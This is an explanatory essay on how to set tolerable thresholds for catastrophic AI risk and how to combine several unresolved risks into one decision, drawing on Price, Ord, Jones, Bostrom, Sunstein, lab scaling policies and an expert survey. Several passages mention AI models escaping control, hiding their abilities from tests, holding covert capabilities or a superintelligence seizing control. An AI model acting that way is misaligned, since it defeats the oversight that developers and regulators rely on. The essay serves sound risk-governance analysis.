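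### Numbers for AI since 2025

More recent proposals mostly set numerical limits on quantities other than the probability of catastrophe. In 2025, Raman and colleagues discussed a 25-point limit that applies to an attacker's chance of success. The limits OpenAI proposed in 2026 apply to how well a model predicts text.

Developers have been slow to adopt risk thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum considers hard to implement without better estimates. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a risk threshold. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues) still described capability thresholds as the most common approach. It argues that a capability threshold indicates that harm is possible but often leaves out how likely it is, which makes it hard to justify how strong the safeguards should be.

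None of the American and European legal definitions includes a probability. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately choose the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies and the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. They accept that agreeing on a number would be difficult, but point out that companies already choose one implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model.

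## Why should the tolerated probability be low, and what speaks against it?

Five main arguments support tolerating only a very low probability of catastrophe from AI: the loss would be enormous, nobody could undo it, nobody could learn from it, most of the people at risk never agreed to it, and the estimate of the risk may be wrong. Critics reply that caution also leads to deaths. In calculations of this trade-off, the acceptable risk of extinction ranges from almost zero to more than 90 per cent.

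### The size of the loss

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more damage a danger could do, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Emergency doctors already follow this principle. They investigate many harmless chest pains because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts instead require strong proof before they convict, and let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Price concludes that anyone who dismisses warnings of extinction from AI bears a much heavier burden of proof than those who give them.

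Price also takes a number from aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species, and it is crude partly because AI has no obvious equivalent of a single flight. The bound is also generous by his own principle. A 1-in-10-million chance of a fatal crash means at most 0.000015 expected deaths for a plane with 150 people on board, while the same chance of killing eight billion people means 800.

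The usual objection to a low threshold is known as *Pascal's mugging*. If a large enough loss can outweigh any probability, however small, then anyone who can imagine a route to extinction can demand that everyone else stop what they are doing. In 2013 Nick Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth over a hundred times as much as a million lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström worries deeply about extinction himself, but in *Full speed ahead!* he recalls his unease that politicians might take this literally.

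Shulman and Thornley accept part of the objection in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that a case based on all future generations would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices, so a democratic government can't use it to set policy. But they find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Price replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This is a good answer to people who want to ignore the risk altogether, but it doesn't justify a limit of 1 in 10 million. If developers reduced the risk to 1 in a million, the remaining probability would be tiny, and the objection would apply again.

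### No way back and no second try

A society that delays a technology can still adopt it later, but extinction is permanent. Waiting therefore has some value even to someone who expects to go ahead eventually, because new evidence can change the decision. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and a year of testing would show which. Launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Testing first and launching only if the system is harmless avoids that risk, but forgoes a year of benefits if it is harmless.

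But delay also does irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might prevent most of those deaths. He also warns that a pause intended to be brief could become a permanent ban. Defenders of delay can reply that humanity survives these deaths and keeps the ability to choose, which it would lose in an extinction. The strength of this reply depends on how much weight one gives to people who have not been born yet, and it offers little to people who are dying now.

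Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the failure, and Price calls trial and error a luxury that novel risks don't allow. The best objection is that developers can learn from near misses and weaker systems instead. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the dangerous system itself under controlled conditions, before anyone deploys it.

Such studies could reveal a very dangerous system, but it would be hard to use them to confirm a low risk. In one of Bostrom's simulations, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed at 10 per cent, the system would pass five tests in a row 59 per cent of the time. If it stayed at 20 per cent, the system would do so 33 per cent of the time. Bostrom acknowledges that tests like these can pick out "clearly terrible" systems but can't reliably distinguish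 a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They are far too imprecise to show that a system meets a limit of 1 in a million.

### Risk without consent

A company that builds a dangerous AI system risks the lives of people who have never heard of it, unlike climbers, who choose to risk their own. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected, alongside numerical limits, as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable. Britain's upper limit on tolerable risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who have some knowledge of the danger and are paid to accept it.

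A strict consent requirement would give each of eight billion people a veto. Häggström admits that this would amount to a complete ban on superintelligence, which even he thinks may go too far. He suggests asking for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population instead.

People who are old, sick or poor could object that nobody asked for their consent to a delay. Bostrom points out that they have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. One reply is that exposing someone to a new danger is usually worse than failing to rescue them from an existing one. This principle protects people who don't want to take the risk, but Häggström's majority rule weakens that protection, because a majority could still risk everyone else's lives. Consent is therefore more useful for deciding who should set the limit than for deciding what the limit should be.

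### When the estimate may be wrong

A low estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and this is the only part that a safety report normally gives. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case the risk would be 1 in a thousand. The total is

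0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001099

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven parts come from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely help.

A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal examined papers as closely as the top journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

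Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into three kinds: an inadequate theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If the theory has a 99.5 per cent chance of being adequate, the model a 99 per cent chance given an adequate theory, and the calculation a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the argument has a 98.4 per cent chance of being sound.

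An error can make an estimate too high or too low, but when the estimate is already close to zero, the true figure can be much higher and only slightly lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case. A physicist discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, although nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

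Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no safety case could be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the problem. In the example above, suppose a second argument supports the same estimate and also has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. With AI, however, two arguments may well rely on the same tests or the same theory of how models behave, so one mistake could undermine both.

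The formula matters much less when the estimated risk is high. A small chance of error hardly changes a 10 per cent risk, and it reduces an estimate close to 100 per cent. The formula is therefore a reason to distrust claims that a system is extremely safe, but it does not support predictions of near-certain catastrophe.

A stricter limit would lead developers to produce even smaller numbers from arguments that are no more reliable. Rule-makers would do better to require independent arguments and to include the chance of a flawed argument in the total risk estimate. The space shuttle shows the danger of relying on the official figure. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster.

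### The risks of being careful

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argued that if people had to prove every choice safe before making it, they could not choose anything, including doing nothing. For example, a regulator that delays a drug may prevent side effects but also let patients die for lack of treatment. Sunstein thought people believe the principle gives them an answer because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

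Sunstein later examined a narrower rule, called *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In his article *Maximin* (2020), he called it a poor rule for regulation in general but saw four situations in which it can make sense:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is improbable but so bad that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still support preventing it.
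- The probabilities have a "fat tail", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Sunstein is more hesitant to apply maximin because of a fat tail or unknown probabilities if preventing the worst case is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. He notes that a new technology can also offer "miracles", the opposite of worst cases, and AI may bring both. His conditions therefore support a short delay much better than a permanent ban, because a delay only postpones the miracles.

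Delay may also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a careful developer could launch a system with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, while its rival's version would carry a 6 per cent risk. If the careful developer withdraws and the rival has a 50 per cent chance of launching, the overall risk rises to 3 per cent. Withdrawing reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of launching is below one in three. Amodei, whose company is one of the leaders, considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he does want the industry to slow down.

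This argument applies to a developer that stops on its own, and it is weaker against a limit that binds every developer. It also depends on the developer being more careful than its rivals, which every developer has a reason to believe about itself. Bostrom warns that even a shared pause might push work into secret or military programmes, or lead governments to build oppressive systems of control to enforce it. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended.

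### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. It should continue as long as

δ × *v* < *g*

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10.

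The value of life rises with income, because richer people get less out of each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

This assumption greatly changes the answer. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. With γ at 3, the total risk falls to 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI in any of these cases. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up", so the useful result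 is how much the answer changes rather than any one figure.

In his second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
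|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent. This is because, on a scale where death is 0 and life today is 6, no amount of wealth can raise a person's wellbeing above 7. Someone with no other hope of getting richer should therefore accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death, or about 14 per cent, in exchange for unlimited wealth. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain in wellbeing anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

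Longer lives have a much larger effect because extra years do not lose value in the model the way extra dollars do. If Jones also gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk can fall or rise. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if it does, because all future generations would live longer too.

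Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower limits. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's paper, *The AI Dilemma*, adds growth from sources other than AI and pauses for safety work, and both weaken the case for accepting a high risk. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and the corrected results support pauses that were absent from his original results.

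Even if some risk is worth accepting, it may still be worth paying a lot to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which US agencies typically value a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US yearly income per head. In his main calculation, he assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and that spending could remove at most half of it. He finds that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of national income on reducing the risk over a decade, even without counting future generations. Britain similarly imposes a duty to keep reducing risks that are already below the upper limit.

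### How long is it worth waiting?

Since 2021, several writers have asked when to launch advanced AI instead of whether to launch it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching too soon against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. For example, when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90 to 91 per cent, waiting improves humanity's chances of survival if the risk of some other existential catastrophe that year is below about 1.1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI. He also found that selfish actors should accept more risk.

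In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An immediate launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

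Those limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best choice is often to wait, but usually for less than ten years. The wait is longest when safety research progresses slowly but steadily. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

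Bostrom's delays are probably too short because he assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year before the launch, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, since most people are not yet old. The model therefore overstates deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of about three.

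Häggström's more basic complaints are that Bostrom leaves out future generations and assumes that people want long lives much more than they seem to. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom also told critics on the forum LessWrong that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people. His 97 per cent figure is therefore a result about life expectancy under certain assumptions, and he did not propose it as a policy limit.

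### What researchers' estimates can justify

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI will end humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. But in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only about 0.4 per cent.

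Nearly all of these figures are far above the limits that cautious rule-makers have suggested. Spread evenly over 30 years, Hinton's range is 0.35 to 0.74 per cent a year, roughly 175 to 370 times the 0.002 per cent limit in the treaty proposal. Even the tournament figure is about 0.005 per cent a year, two and a half times that limit. Someone who accepts the limit can therefore conclude that the risk is too high without first settling who is right about AI.

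The answer is less clear in Jones's model. With γ at 2, Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent risk is too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespan. Two people could agree with Hinton about the danger and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they expect different medical advances from AI.

The estimates are good evidence that the risk deserves attention, since many of the people giving them know the technology well and some have a financial interest in playing down the risk. They also support spending on safety research and asking developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe. But they are a poor basis for an exact limit. Nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions, and the survey and the tournament used different questions and periods. Most are also personal judgements, so an outsider can't separately examine the theory,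 model and calculations behind them, as Ord and colleagues recommend.

An estimate also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk through their choices. A forecaster may give a low estimate because they expect strict regulation, and if a government then decided not to regulate because the estimate was low, the estimate would be wrong. To set a trigger, a government would need to know how the risk differs between systems and how much each safeguard reduces it, which it can't learn from a single figure for AI as a whole.

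## Is one unresolved risk enough, or do several have to add up?

A safety review of a new model usually produces findings on several risks, and someone has to turn them into one decision on whether work continues. Reviewers may be satisfied about weapons, for example, but unsure about cyberattacks and worried about loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all written policies under which a single serious risk can be enough to stop a model. None of the four requires a set number of risks to be unresolved at once.

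### When is a risk resolved?

A risk is unresolved until the responsible body accepts that safeguards have reduced it to the tolerated level. Ziosi and colleagues explain that, under general risk management standards, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then keeps reducing each risk until it meets them. A rule-maker therefore has to decide who can declare a risk resolved, what evidence they need, and what reopens it.

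Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff first estimate the risk that remains from each danger after safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models.

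Anthropic can therefore launch a model while a risk is still high, if it thinks the benefits outweigh that risk or that rivals pose the same danger anyway. It promises to say publicly when it believes a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. But a launch alone doesn't show that every risk on the list was low.

The evidence that a risk has been resolved is often a chain of arguments rather than a test score. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used eight main claims to assess the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its other protections would prevent a catastrophe. The reliability of the whole argument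 depends on how these claims fit together, so a regulator would need to specify how strong each one must be.

Anthropic mostly judges its own evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and also leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has proposed that the law go further by requiring outside testing and letting regulators block training or release if they find the risks unacceptable.

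Anthropic reconsiders the question every three to six months, when it publishes a new risk report. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These extra analyses are for new models, but Stelling and colleagues point out that an old model can become more dangerous as attackers find new methods or build better software around it. A rule should therefore also require developers to reassess a risk when a safeguard fails or someone finds a new way to misuse the model.

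### Four rules for reading the list

There are four simple ways to get from a list of risks to a decision:

- *Any one.* The model stops if a single risk is unresolved.
- *Worst category.* Reviewers give each risk a level, such as medium or high, and the highest level determines the response. A minor open risk does not stop the model.
- *Count.* The model stops once a set number of risks, such as three, are unresolved.
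- *Total probability.* The model stops if the chance of at least one catastrophe, from any cause, is above a limit.

Companies and governments do not use these names, so the next table gives the closest match.

| Text | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Any one | No development or release if a company can't keep risks below its thresholds |
| OpenAI, until April 2025 | Worst category | No release above "medium" risk |
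| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Any one | Each High or Critical capability needs adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Any one | Each critical capability level needs adequate safeguards |
| Meta, 2025 | Worst category | High blocks release; Critical can stop development |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Any one | No training or release unless safeguards keep risks acceptable |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall judgement | Weighs each risk, then the total, then the benefits |
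| EU Code of Practice | Up to each company | Signatories decide which risks are acceptable |
| Treaty proposal, 2024 | Probability, for one risk | Loss of control below, for instance, 0.002 per cent a year |
| Amodei's proposal, 2026 | Up to the regulator | Regulators can block work if they find the risks unacceptable |

None of these texts sets a number of unresolved risks as its threshold. Anthropic has changed its rule the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. The company now weighs everything together without stating a probability, which gives it more room to proceed with one risk unresolved. It keeps a stricter rule for one situation. If it has a significant lead with a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk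 is contained.

### One list, four decisions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The invented example below uses these six risks.

A hypothetical regulator estimates the yearly chance that a model will cause each of six kinds of catastrophe. It closes a risk at 0.5 per cent or less and rates it critical above 1.5 per cent. Under the worst-category rule, the regulator stops the model only if a risk is critical. Under the count rule, it stops the model if three or more risks are open. Under the total-probability rule, it stops the model if the total is above 2 per cent. For now, the regulator calculates that total by adding the six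 estimates. The table shows four possible results of its review, in per cent.

| | A: first review | B: after fixes | C: one large risk | D: three medium risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Sudden loss of control | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Gradual loss of control | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Environmental damage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
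| Geopolitical conflict | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **2.9** | **2.3** | **1.85** | **1.95** |
| Any one | Stop | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Worst category | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| Count of three | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Total probability | Stop | Stop | Continue | Continue |

In case B the developer has resolved all six risks on the list, but the total risk is still too high, and a regulator that checks only individual risks will miss this. In case C the count rule allows a model with a 1.6 per cent yearly chance of escaping control, because it has no other unresolved risk.

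Case C is the main argument against basing the threshold on the number of unresolved risks. A single unresolved risk can lead to catastrophe, and good protection against weapons does not stop a model from escaping control.

Another weakness of the any-one rule is that it gets stricter as the list of risks gets longer. If reviewers wrongly leave a harmless risk open 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a harmless model has a 47 per cent chance of being stopped on a list of six risks and a 92 per cent chance on a list of 24. A rule that requires three open risks would stop the harmless model only 1.6 per cent of the time on the list of six. But if one of the six risks is real and the reviewers find it, this rule stops the dangerous model only if they also wrongly leave open at least two of the other five, which happens about 8 per cent of the time.

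Requiring several warning signs makes more sense when each is weak evidence of the same danger. One odd test result may be an accident, but three different tests that all suggest a model is hiding its abilities are much harder to dismiss. When reviewers have good evidence of one serious danger, there is little reason to require more signs.

### Splitting and merging risks

A developer that writes its own list can also change the result without making the model safer. In case A, it could divide the 0.9 per cent risk of cyberattacks into attacks on banks and attacks on power grids, at 0.45 per cent each. Both are below the regulator's 0.5 per cent limit, so the developer could close them. Under a count rule, the developer would benefit from merging risks. In case D, it could combine weapons, cyberattacks and conflict into one entry called "misuse" and have one open risk instead of three. Opponents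 of the model could split one open risk into three.

Merging works against the developer if the regulator also uses the worst-category rule, because the combined entry has a 1.8 per cent risk and becomes critical. Splitting and merging don't change the total as long as all the risk is still counted. A regulator can limit both tactics by writing the list itself, or at least by requiring developers to explain every change to it.

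Safety engineers rank open risks by severity instead of counting them. They keep a *hazard log*, a running record of each known hazard, its severity and likelihood, what they have done about it, and why they consider it closed. One open hazard that could destroy an aircraft takes priority over twenty that could bruise a passenger. Ranking by severity also makes it less useful to split a hazard into two entries, because each half of a deadly hazard is less likely but just as deadly.

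### Adding up the chances

The total-probability rule requires someone to combine the individual risks, and the answer depends on how the risks are linked. If ten risks each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 0.0956

or about 9.6 per cent. This is slightly less than the sum of 10 per cent because more than one catastrophe may happen.

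If the risks are linked, the chance of at least one catastrophe can be anywhere between the largest single risk and the sum of them all:

largest *p* ≤ P(at least one) ≤ *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

The upper limit is the sum of the risks, or 100 per cent if the sum is higher. For the ten risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore between 1 and 10 per cent. It is 1 per cent if all ten catastrophes share a cause and always happen together, for example because criminals steal one model and use it for everything. It is 10 per cent if any one catastrophe rules out the others.

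A regulator that looks only at the chance of at least one catastrophe will underrate a shared cause, because linking the risks lowers that chance while making it more likely that all the catastrophes happen together. Ten independent risks of 1 per cent each have only a 0.43 per cent chance of producing two or more catastrophes. If they all share one cause, there is a 1 per cent chance of all ten at once.

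Links could also change the decision in case B, where the total could be between 0.5 and 2.3 per cent and the limit is 2 per cent. If the developer has to show that the total is below the limit, it must show that the risks overlap, but if the regulator has to show that the total is above the limit, it must show that there is little overlap.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw one another's ratings and anonymous reasons and could revise their own ratings. They rated only risks they knew about, so each risk has between 34 and 163 ratings.

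For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no further measures, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

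Without further measures, the average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. With better mitigation, all 24 estimates were still at least 5 per cent, and five were above 10 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 per cent. Centralization of power was at 11 per cent, as was inequality and unemployment. The estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent.

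These figures are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since one tournament required 800 million deaths. The survey's money threshold is also low relative to its death threshold. It works out at $100,000 per death, whereas California's works out at $20 million per person killed or injured. An expert could therefore give a high figure while expecting an expensive disaster that killed few people. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and who rate only their own specialty, may also be more worried than other experts.

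Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 risks into one number. They didn't ask about the combined probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were instead independent, and each had exactly a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 71 per cent.

The categories also overlap. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so multiplying the figures counts the same disaster twice. Competition between developers is listed as a separate risk, although much of its harm comes from making other disasters more likely. The 24 risks also include the risk to the welfare of AI systems, which the scale was not designed to measure and many participants found hard to rate.

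Disagreement among the experts can also make the combined risk look too high. Suppose half of them give each of the 24 risks a probability of 10 per cent and the other half give each zero. The average for each risk is 5 per cent, and combining these averages as if the risks were independent gives a 71 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. But the pessimists' estimates imply a chance of 92 per cent, even if they treat the risks as independent, and the optimists' imply zero, so the average of the two totals is 46 per cent. The 71 per cent figure is higher because the calculation treats the 24 averages as independent, when they all depend on the same underlying question of how dangerous AI is.

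The survey's averages for the better-mitigation case are consistent with a total risk anywhere from 12 per cent, the largest single figure, to 100 per cent, depending on how the risks are linked. But even 12 per cent over five years is far above any limit safety regulators use for large accidents. If the estimates are roughly right, a regulator can conclude that the total is too high without knowing how the risks are linked.

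Deciding whom the regulator should stop is harder. The estimates are for AI as a whole, and a developer can't resolve inequality or the centralization of power by adding a filter to its model. If one unresolved risk were enough to stop a developer, listing these risks could block every new model indefinitely, including models that made them no worse. A rule that stops a particular developer should therefore use risks that the developer's model contributes to and that the developer can reduce.

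### Small harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that leaving broad social harms off the list creates a different danger. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control and killing everyone. Kasirzadeh argues that an *accumulative* catastrophe is also possible, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until a shock that people would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

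She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into important networks, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts the authorities enough to cooperate with them. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

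Chin makes a related point using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, several minor failures can combine into a disaster nobody foresaw, even if each part seems to be working as intended. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A system could meet that goal even if two small failures together would kill people.

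Reviewers who examine risks one at a time may underestimate the combined risk. In an invented example, a huge cyberattack has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. In a healthy society, one such attack in 10,000 would cause permanent collapse. If AI has badly damaged either public trust or the economy, the rate rises to one in 1,000, and if it has badly damaged both, to one in ten. A reviewer who studies the loss of trust and assumes that the economy is sound calculates a yearly risk of collapse of 0.002 per cent. A colleague who studies the economy and assumes that trust is intact gets the same figure, so the two risks add up to 0.004 per cent. If AI has damaged both, the actual risk is 0.2 per cent, 50 times as high.

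This doesn't contradict the rule that a total can't exceed the sum of its parts. That rule holds only if all the figures are based on the same assumptions, and here each reviewer assumed the other's problem was absent. The any-one and worst-category rules would fail because both risks look tiny. A count might catch the problem, but only by luck, since it would treat two unrelated risks the same way. The total-probability rule would work if the reviewers estimated each risk given everything else that was going wrong, which requires some understanding of how the harms interact.

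Few existing rules require adding risks together. California's single-incident clause excludes slow social harms. Anthropic assesses overall risk, but its policy requires it to cover four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, and automated research. Adding those up would not reveal a slow social harm such as a loss of public trust in the news.

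Kasirzadeh makes a good case that harms can interact, but a weaker one that the result would be existential. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic. Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate its probability or say how much erosion would be too much. She also offers a more modest version of her argument, that accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. This version is much easier to accept, and is enough to show that separate reviews can miss something important.

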